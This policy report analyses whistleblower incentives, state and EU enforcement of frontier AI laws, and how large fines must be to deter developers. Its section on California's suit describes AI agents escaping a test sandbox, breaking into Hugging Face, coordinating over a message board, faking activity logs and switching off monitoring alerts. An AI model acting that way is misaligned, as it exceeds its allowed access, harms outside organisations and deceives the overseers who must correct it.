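The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits that year, while the government opened 401 other investigations. Qui tam suits produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The government may never collect some of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* reports that the total includes judgments under appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against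 the drug company Janssen.

The Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* offers the best sign that these suits reach violations the government would otherwise leave alone. The law firm reports that 43% of the year's qui tam recoveries, about $2.3 billion, came from suits the government had declined to take over. Most of that sum comes from the Janssen judgment and would be lost if an appeal succeeded. Even so, whistleblowers won cases that federal lawyers had reviewed and decided not to pursue. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois deny a private right of action, so whistleblowers can't use them to bring a case that the government has declined.

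### Do rewards bring more people forward?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who exposes a fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other industry characteristics, which makes it less likely that the cause is healthcare workers being more concerned about misconduct that could hurt patients.

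Three whistleblowers in their sample whose qui tam cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting between five and ten years. A reward of $100,000 may not have the same effect.

A later study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (Journal of Accounting Research, 2021) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. They used appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentives for False Claims Act suits in some parts of the country. Where the incentives became stronger, employees filed more suits. The government also investigated suits for longer, and joined and settled larger shares of them. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

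Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of rewards from other motives more cleanly, but they are less realistic. In "Motivating Whistleblowers" (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law in a way that harmed others. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely. The researchers also varied whether others could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower, and found that people reported more when the public understood the harm and less when it didn't. The second result is discouraging for AI safety, because few people could explain why a skipped biological test matters.

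Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested whistleblower protection in a 2020 experiment with employers, employees and prosecutors. When protection was easy to obtain, employees made more true and false reports, because a weak employee could use a false report to avoid dismissal. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem. SB 53's requirement of "reasonable cause to believe" falls between protecting any report and demanding proof, so the experiment gives some support for keeping that condition.

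### What reporting costs the employee

In the draft by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became public said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

Some of these employees may already have been in disputes with their employers. Of the cases with named employees, 29% involved a wrongful dismissal suit, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those people were fired for speaking up or spoke up because they were fired. Many other employees stayed anonymous, 45% according to one part of the draft and 37% according to another. Either figure suggests that a large minority expected to suffer if they were identified.

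A reward doesn't always make up for this. For a 2010 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits against drug companies. The median reward was about $3 million, but most of the whistleblowers thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Because they had all won, they aren't a representative sample of people who report misconduct.

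### Three objections to paying whistleblowers

Critics worry most about false or worthless reports, and the SEC receives many. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal year 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The agency also denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025 and barred five from the programme, which it can do to anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims. Sorting through these tips and claims takes time. The volume may increase, since whistleblower lawyers say that artificial intelligence is leading to a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

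Rewards give people little reason to invent tips, because a worthless tip earns no money. Dyck and colleagues found fewer frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare, where whistleblowers can earn qui tam rewards, than in industries without those rewards. The practical problem is the cost of screening tips, which would burden a small state office more than the SEC. Reports about frontier developers should at least be easier to screen, because these laws cover only a handful of companies and an official can ask which promise the company broke.

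Employers also object that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. This concern is reasonable for safety, where the fastest remedy may be to tell someone who can stop a release. But 18 of the 22 company insiders Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had first tried to resolve the matter internally. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting, but it may increase the award of someone who tried it. A state programme could copy that rule, but it should not make internal reporting compulsory, because Dunmore's engineer would then have to warn the vice-president who had decided to skip the test.

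The third objection is that money might displace moral motives. An employee who would have reported a danger out of duty may feel that a reward makes her look greedy, or may treat the decision as a financial one and conclude that it doesn't pay. Butler and colleagues found no substantial effect of this kind in their experiment. But "The Incentives Matrix" (Feldman and Lobel, 2010), which asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to different legal incentives in hypothetical cases, found that offering a reward led to less reporting in some circumstances.

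Everyone Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said the reward had not motivated them. People have an obvious reason to say so, but if it is true of many whistleblowers, rewards mainly compensate people who would have acted anyway. The objection seems most serious for small rewards, which may make reporting seem less moral without being large enough for people to afford to do it. A state AI programme would risk paying rewards that small.

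### What a reward would be worth at an AI developer

Suppose California adopted the SEC's percentages and fined Dunmore the maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The engineer who reported it would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. If California also adopted the SEC's threshold, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, she would receive nothing. At the same percentages, a $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would bring an award of between $300,000 and $900,000.

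These sums are small for someone with valuable shares in an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI. To pay an employee $2 million, the state would need to collect a fine of about $6.7 million at the 30% rate, or $20 million at 10%.

The engineer also can't be sure of the reward. Suppose she sees a one in five chance that her report leads to a $1 million fine that the state actually collects. If the reward is 30% of the fine, it is worth $60,000 to her on average. If she also has $2 million in shares she has not yet earned, and sees a one in four chance of losing them, her expected loss is $500,000. The fine would have to be about $8.3 million for the expected reward to match that loss. These odds are invented, but an employee would have to make a similar estimate.

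Protection affects her decision to report more than a reward does. If a strong law against retaliation cut the chance of losing her shares from 25% to 5%, her expected loss would fall to $100,000, and a fine of about $1.7 million would be enough for the reward to offset it. With fines as low as California's, a state would probably get more reports by making its protection reliable than by offering a percentage of the fine. Raising the fines would make a percentage more attractive.

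No law can fully protect a whistleblower's equity. Her shares could lose value if her report led to a scandal or a delayed release, even if nobody retaliated against her. Colleagues who own shares would lose money too, which may make them less sympathetic. But experienced AI engineers have skills that many companies want, so they may recover from a dismissal more easily than the accountants and salespeople in older studies.

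Anonymity would protect the engineer less than it protects a typical corporate whistleblower, because only a few people at Dunmore knew about the skipped test, whereas dozens of people may handle a false set of accounts. The SEC lets people report anonymously through a lawyer, and California's hotline could offer the same option, but the facts in a report can still identify its author.

A percentage reward has another weakness for AI safety, which is that it pays only when a violation leads to a fine. An employee who discovers that a model is dangerous would earn nothing if the company had kept every promise, even if her warning saved lives. A fixed payment for useful information would fit such cases better, but the state would need to decide what counts as useful before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

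Percentage rewards can also encourage delay, because a longer violation may lead to a larger penalty and therefore a larger payment. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. A state could do the same, and should probably be stricter about delays in reporting dangerous models than the SEC is about delays in reporting misleading accounts.

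Some AI employees may already qualify for a much larger reward under federal law. Suppose Dunmore sold its model to a federal agency for $40 million, under a contract that required the outside test, and falsely certified that the test had taken place. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, damages under the False Claims Act would be three times that, or $120 million, and the engineer's share would be between $18 million and $36 million. Dunmore would argue that the agency received a working model and lost very little. But the Justice Department uses the act against contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements, so a similar case about safety testing is plausible. The SEC's programme could also apply if Dunmore had misled investors about the test.

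Evidence from AI companies would be more useful than another study of accounting fraud. An independent organisation could regularly survey current and former staff, without recording their names or teams, and ask whether they had seen their employer break a safety promise, whom they told, and what happened next. It could also ask whether they had heard of the Attorney General's hotline. If most had not, California could publicise it for less than it would cost to pay rewards.

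## How have regulators used these tools against AI developers so far?

By late November 2026, no regulator had announced a penalty under a frontier AI law. Governments have acted against AI developers, mostly OpenAI, but under older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. The main example, California's November 16 suit over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, has not yet been decided.

### The attack on Hugging Face

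In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks to measure their full ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

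The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get into OpenAI's wider research network. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. OpenAI says they chose Hugging Face because it might hold the test answers. They got in with stolen credentials and another previously unknown vulnerability, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

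According to Mission Local's summary of a later investigation by METR, the evaluation organisation, around 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate with each other, and 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. The state didn't need a whistleblower to learn about the attack because the victim was another company with its own security staff, whereas a skipped safety test has no such victim to report it.

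### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About seven weeks later, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

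The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and removed their safeguards for testing anyway. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

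The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into code databases and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK, in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), interprets these incidents as losses of control that OpenAI itself reported to the state, and says nobody has confirmed that each one led to an attack.

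One of the state's two legal claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General had already told developers in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that the legislature deliberately wrote this law broadly. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

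The claim about misleading statements looks like the stronger part of the case, at least where OpenAI was specific. If the company told the public that someone constantly oversaw its tests, the state can compare that with records of who was watching the agents in July. OpenAI will probably reply that its more general assurances only described what it was trying to do.

The other claim is public nuisance. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes anyone with an internet-connected computer to attack, and that this harm outweighs the social value of testing models that way.

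The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, California's Court of Appeal largely upheld a ruling that three paint companies had to pay to remove lead paint from old homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers after a long trial. OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that its main victim was one company, not a community. The state will answer that the losses of control kept happening.

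California has sued OpenAI and wants the court to order it to run its tests safely, with monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so a win for the state would give a judge more control over OpenAI's testing than anyone has under that law.

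### The dispute over the subpoenas

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It claims the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about.

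OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. When the state served its subpoena, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would provide information about the incident and its response. After the state sued, he told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major developers have found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

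Seven weeks is a short time to hand over records of dozens of incidents, so some delay would not prove obstruction. But the state describes receiving only records that OpenAI had already published or sent to someone else. If that is right, the state had received almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, which is the information it most needs.

Suing helps California get information from OpenAI even if its legal claims fail. The state can question the company's employees under oath and ask a judge to punish it for withholding documents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch.

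Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The complaint also cites a research report published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing this kind of research is legally risky. A court could reduce that risk by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

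OpenAI is right that its competitors have had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases of agents entering other organisations' systems without permission. But a company can't usually defend itself by showing that others did the same thing, and the state can sue those competitors later.

A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response was due in mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI may argue that the judge should dismiss the case because the company broke no law, even if every alleged fact is true.

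### Why the attack did not trigger SB 53

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has suggested the damage came close to $1 billion.

Snow may have been too quick to rule out the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developer to get around monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. KQED, however, reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

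Agents that fake their own logs seem to be deceiving the developer, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A court could reasonably decide either way. Snow's opinion does not bind it, and METR published its findings about the logs only after Snow testified.

A better example of a reportable incident may be the case in which agents suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI, since OpenAI had deployed the agents for internal work. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

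A developer can also violate SB 53 without any reportable incident, by departing from its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California alleges similar conduct by OpenAI, claiming that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. But the state does not cite SB 53 in the complaint's caption or introduction, and it seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

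Bonta's office may have had several reasons for this choice. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't authorise an order to change how a company tests its models. SB 53 also covers an internal policy only if it is part of the published framework, and OpenAI could argue that its statements about sandboxes had nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Judges have interpreted the Unfair Competition Law for decades, but nobody has yet litigated a penalty under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, as the basis for a claim of "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law.

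Legislators have criticized the gap. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. The emergency office replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

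### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed in a LinkedIn post requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security.

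Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. It is less clear how far this reverses the company's earlier position. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Fortune reports that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026), OpenAI complained about conflicting state rules in its August 2025 letter to the governor without naming SB 53. The article describes the shift as a change of emphasis more than a documented reversal.

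The proposal would fill part of the gap by requiring developers to watch for attacks like the one on Hugging Face while a model is still in testing. But the wording OpenAI published doesn't clearly require them to report what they find to the state. It also doesn't cover an agent that damages another company's systems without touching confidential information.

OpenAI might gain from the change. Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI has said that its own improvements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its rivals. OpenAI's self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad one. The post came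 ten days before the end of California's legislative session, which left almost no time to pass an amendment in 2026.

### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 for each violation, far below SB 53's $1 million. But the number of violations can be huge, and the state is asking for the penalty against each defendant. Under the Unfair Competition Law, judges setting the amount also consider factors including how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets and net worth, whereas SB 53 mentions only severity.

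The law doesn't define a violation, so judges choose how to count violations to suit the case. Here is what several possible ways of counting would mean for OpenAI. The numbers of days and misled customers are invented, and the other figures come from published accounts of the incidents.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
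| Each day a misleading statement stayed online for a year | 365 | $912,500 | about $1.8 million |
| Each agent that joined the July attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action against Hugging Face | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each of one million misled customers | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, so the choice of unit matters far more than whether the judge awards the full $2,500.

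California's case against Johnson & Johnson shows how counting each misleading communication as a separate violation can produce a large penalty. The state accused the company of hiding serious risks of its pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, from doctors and patients. In 2020, a trial judge found about 275,000 violations, counting communications such as marketing brochures and the instructions packed with the devices. He imposed a civil penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of almost $344 million.

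In 2022 the Court of Appeal reduced the total to about $302 million. It removed the penalties for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what anyone said in them. It accepted the rest of the count, and the state's high court declined to review the decision.

The state's case against OpenAI differs from the Johnson & Johnson case in two ways that could keep the total penalty down. The judgment against Johnson & Johnson covered violations of both the Unfair Competition Law and a separate false-advertising law, which the caption of the OpenAI complaint doesn't cite. Johnson & Johnson also packaged its misleading instructions with the product, while OpenAI's safety claims mostly appear in blog posts and technical reports that few customers read.

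The case against Overstock, an online retailer, may be a closer comparison. Local prosecutors in California sued the company for comparing its prices with misleadingly high "list prices" on its heavily visited website. The trial court imposed a penalty of about $6.8 million, based on the number of days the company broke the law, and an appeals court upheld it in 2017. If a judge treats OpenAI's published safety claims the same way, the penalty could be very small for a company of its size.

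The state would have the best chance of a larger sum if it showed that particular customers received and relied on a safety claim. A business that bought access to OpenAI's models after reading assurances about monitoring would be a good example. Multiplying $2,500 by the number of Californians who have used ChatGPT would probably fail. In a 1979 case about newspaper advertising, a California appeals court refused to assume that the legislature wanted a penalty for every subscriber, and looked for a number more closely related to what the advertiser stood to gain.

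OpenAI might care more about the court's order than the penalty. If a company intentionally disobeys an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, it can owe up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. These penalties would still be small for OpenAI, but a judge can also hold the company in contempt.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 from The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it chose to treat as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released it without them. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB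 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only to models that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office has not announced a case about the release.

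The Midas Project's reading may be more natural, since the company could easily have written a condition about long-range autonomy into the relevant sentence. But a court would hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one plausible reading of its own document. In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous clause against whoever wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, but the same approach would make sense for SB 53, because only the developer can clarify the text before a release.

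OpenAI had also explained its interpretation when it released the model, so it would be hard to show that the company misled anyone about it. The July attack makes the missing safeguards look more important, but it doesn't prove that the framework required them in February.

### Other cases in the United States

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The defendants in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) include five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The complaint makes ten claims over more than 80 pages, according to PPC Land. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and suitable for children although it knew the product was unsafe. The state links ChatGPT to suicides, mass shootings and financial fraud. According to Fortune (2026), it also accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

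Naming Altman increases the pressure, because a company can pay a fine from its revenue but an executive may have to defend his own conduct in court. Florida's consumer protection law also allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times California's amount.

In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Several other attorneys general are investigating breaches connected with OpenAI's models, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

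Florida and the eight states focus mainly on harm to individual users, which the frontier AI laws usually do not cover. These cases may still affect catastrophic risk indirectly. If a court holds that a developer misled the public by calling its product safe, lawyers will use the ruling in cases about other safety claims.

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents from companies nationwide, so its inquiry could reach developers that no state has sued. But investigations don't always lead to a case. In 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a long list of questions about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data, but it had brought no public case against the company by the time of the new inquiry.

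Private organisations are trying to use the same California law as Bonta. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of failing to control their agents. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

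The groups can ask for a court order, but only public officials can collect the civil penalties. The groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which could be difficult because nobody attacked their computers. If they succeed, private plaintiffs will have a way to challenge unsafe testing even though SB 53 gives them no right to sue for its penalty.

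### The European Union

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It has relied on information requests and has not announced a fine.

The process usually starts with a request for information. The Commission must explain why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn the developer about fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Losing access to that market would probably hurt a developer with many European customers more than most fines would.

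Enforcement has started slowly partly because the law gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models they had already put on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Commission has moved faster under the Digital Services Act, an older law that regulates online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In January 2026 it used that law to open formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social media company, over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

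### Do regulators have enough people?

The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. Their office also handles consumer fraud, pollution, housing and civil rights, and OpenAI can afford to hire far more lawyers. California can hire outside experts to judge whether the sandbox was secure, but hiring them after an attack won't help the state notice the next one.

California has started to build its own expertise. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was setting up an AI oversight programme. He also has some influence over OpenAI that he lacks over other developers, because the company's 2025 restructuring as a for-profit business depended on an agreement with his office.

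Another weakness is that the Office of Emergency Services has no routine way to find incidents that a company fails to report. Its main work is preparing for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and under SB 53 it mostly waits for developers to send it reports. Even with more engineers, it would have had little to examine in July, because the law didn't clearly require OpenAI to send it anything.

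New York's amended law creates an office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies continuously, so it may be better suited to this work than an office that only sues after something has gone wrong. The department will still have to recruit people who understand frontier models and could earn much more at the companies they would supervise.

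The European AI Office is better staffed to regulate AI than any American state. It has more than 125 employees, though many of them work on research funding and policy instead of enforcement. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models.

Outside experts have done much of the technical work so far. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and their report is the best independent account. But OpenAI decided what they could see. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to an 18-day period ending on July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A regulator with a subpoena doesn't have to accept such limits, but it would need staff with similar skills to use what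 it obtained.

Political pressure can weaken enforcement even where an office has enough staff. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who wins an order restricting one of these companies could reduce the revenue that pays for his office. Bonta sued anyway, but a successor might not, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

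## How large must a fine be to deter a large developer?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least as large as the company's gain from breaking the law. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that skips a safety test to release a model two weeks early, the fine would plausibly need to be about $150 million, roughly 150 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. This estimate rests on guesses about the gain and the chance of detection, but California's maximum looks far too low even if the estimate is several times too high.

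### Two rules for setting a fine

The basic rule comes from the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in another way. This reasoning is easier to apply to a company than to a person, because a company can put a dollar value on most of its options.

Suppose a company gains an amount g by breaking the law. With probability p, the state discovers the violation and makes the company pay a fine F. Otherwise the company pays nothing. Its expected fine is p × F, so it does at least as well by complying when:

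p × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / p

If a company gains $10 million from each violation and is fined for one in four, the fine must be at least $40 million to deter it. A $10 million fine would take back the gain from one violation and leave the company with the gain from the other three.

Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) encyclopedia entry, *law, public enforcement of*, gives a different rule, F = h / p, where h is the harm the violation causes. The expected fine then equals the harm, so the company breaks the law only when it gains more than others lose. The rule is meant to permit some violations. A courier who parks illegally for a minute to deliver urgent medicine may do more good than harm, and the fine works as a price for the parking space.

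The gain-based rule suits conduct that the state wants to stop altogether. Becker showed that if an offence always does more harm than good, and catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, the best policy is to set punishments high enough to eliminate it. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats the two rules as special cases of a broader one, in which the punishment equals the net cost of letting one more offence happen, which can be higher or lower than the damage the offence does.

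For a broken safety promise, the gain-based rule is more practical. A skipped test usually hurts nobody, so h has to be an average over disasters that probably won't happen. If skipping the test creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million, and with p at 25% the harm-based fine is $400 million. If the chance is 1 in a million, the fine is $4 million. Experts could easily disagree that much about the chance. The gain is easier to estimate because much of the evidence is in the company's sales forecasts and launch plans, which the Attorney General can subpoena.

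The fine also doesn't need to be low enough to allow worthwhile violations, as a parking fine might be, because a developer that thinks a test is useless can lawfully remove it from its framework.

### What the developers earn

Published figures for OpenAI's revenue differ widely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Ten days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue for September was nearly $50 billion (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026). Reuters' source said the gap came mainly from an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI ordinarily doesn't count those sales.

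EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at still about $50 billion at the end of November. These figures are unaudited and usually come from multiplying one month's revenue by 12. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports actual revenue of $10 billion for the three months to September, which would be $40 billion over a full year. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year.

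A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. The table compares that rate with the maximum fines in current law. The last column shows the largest gain each fine can deter if the company expects a one-in-four chance of paying it.

| Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 10.5 minutes | $250,000 |
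| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 32 minutes | $750,000 |
| 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion (EU) | 11 days | $375 million |

The EU's maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it can be far below what current revenue would imply for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Three percent of its 2025 revenue is about $138 million, while three percent of its current annual rate is about $2 billion, nearly 15 times as much.

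Accounting choices also affect the maximum fine. The $20 billion gap between the two figures for OpenAI would change a 3% maximum by $600 million, even though the company's customers and products would be the same. The Commission would have to decide which sales count before it could calculate the maximum.

### Dunmore's two-week head start

Dunmore, the invented developer, promised an outside test for biological risk and skipped it. Here is an estimate of the fine that would have changed its mind, using four assumptions:

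- Dunmore's annual revenue is $50 billion.
- The test takes five weeks, but Dunmore could have run three of them alongside its other preparations, so skipping it brings the release forward by two weeks.
- The earlier release is worth 2% of two weeks' revenue to Dunmore, after costs.
- Dunmore expects a 25% chance of being caught and fined.

Two weeks' revenue is about $1.9 billion, and 2% of that is about $38 million. Dividing by 0.25 gives a minimum fine of about $152 million.

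The 2% is the weakest assumption, because no one has published a measurement of what a short head start is worth. It might be too high, since most of Dunmore's customers already pay for a subscription and wouldn't leave over a two-week delay. But revenue can also understate what a developer gains by releasing early. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so the company is releasing models to win customers and investors for later years rather than to make a profit this year. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and an early release that added just 0.01% to that would be worth $125 million.

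The next table shows how the minimum fine changes with the gain and the detection probability. Dunmore would gain $96 million if skipping the test saved all five weeks.

| Gain from the violation | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $10 million | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million | $20 million |
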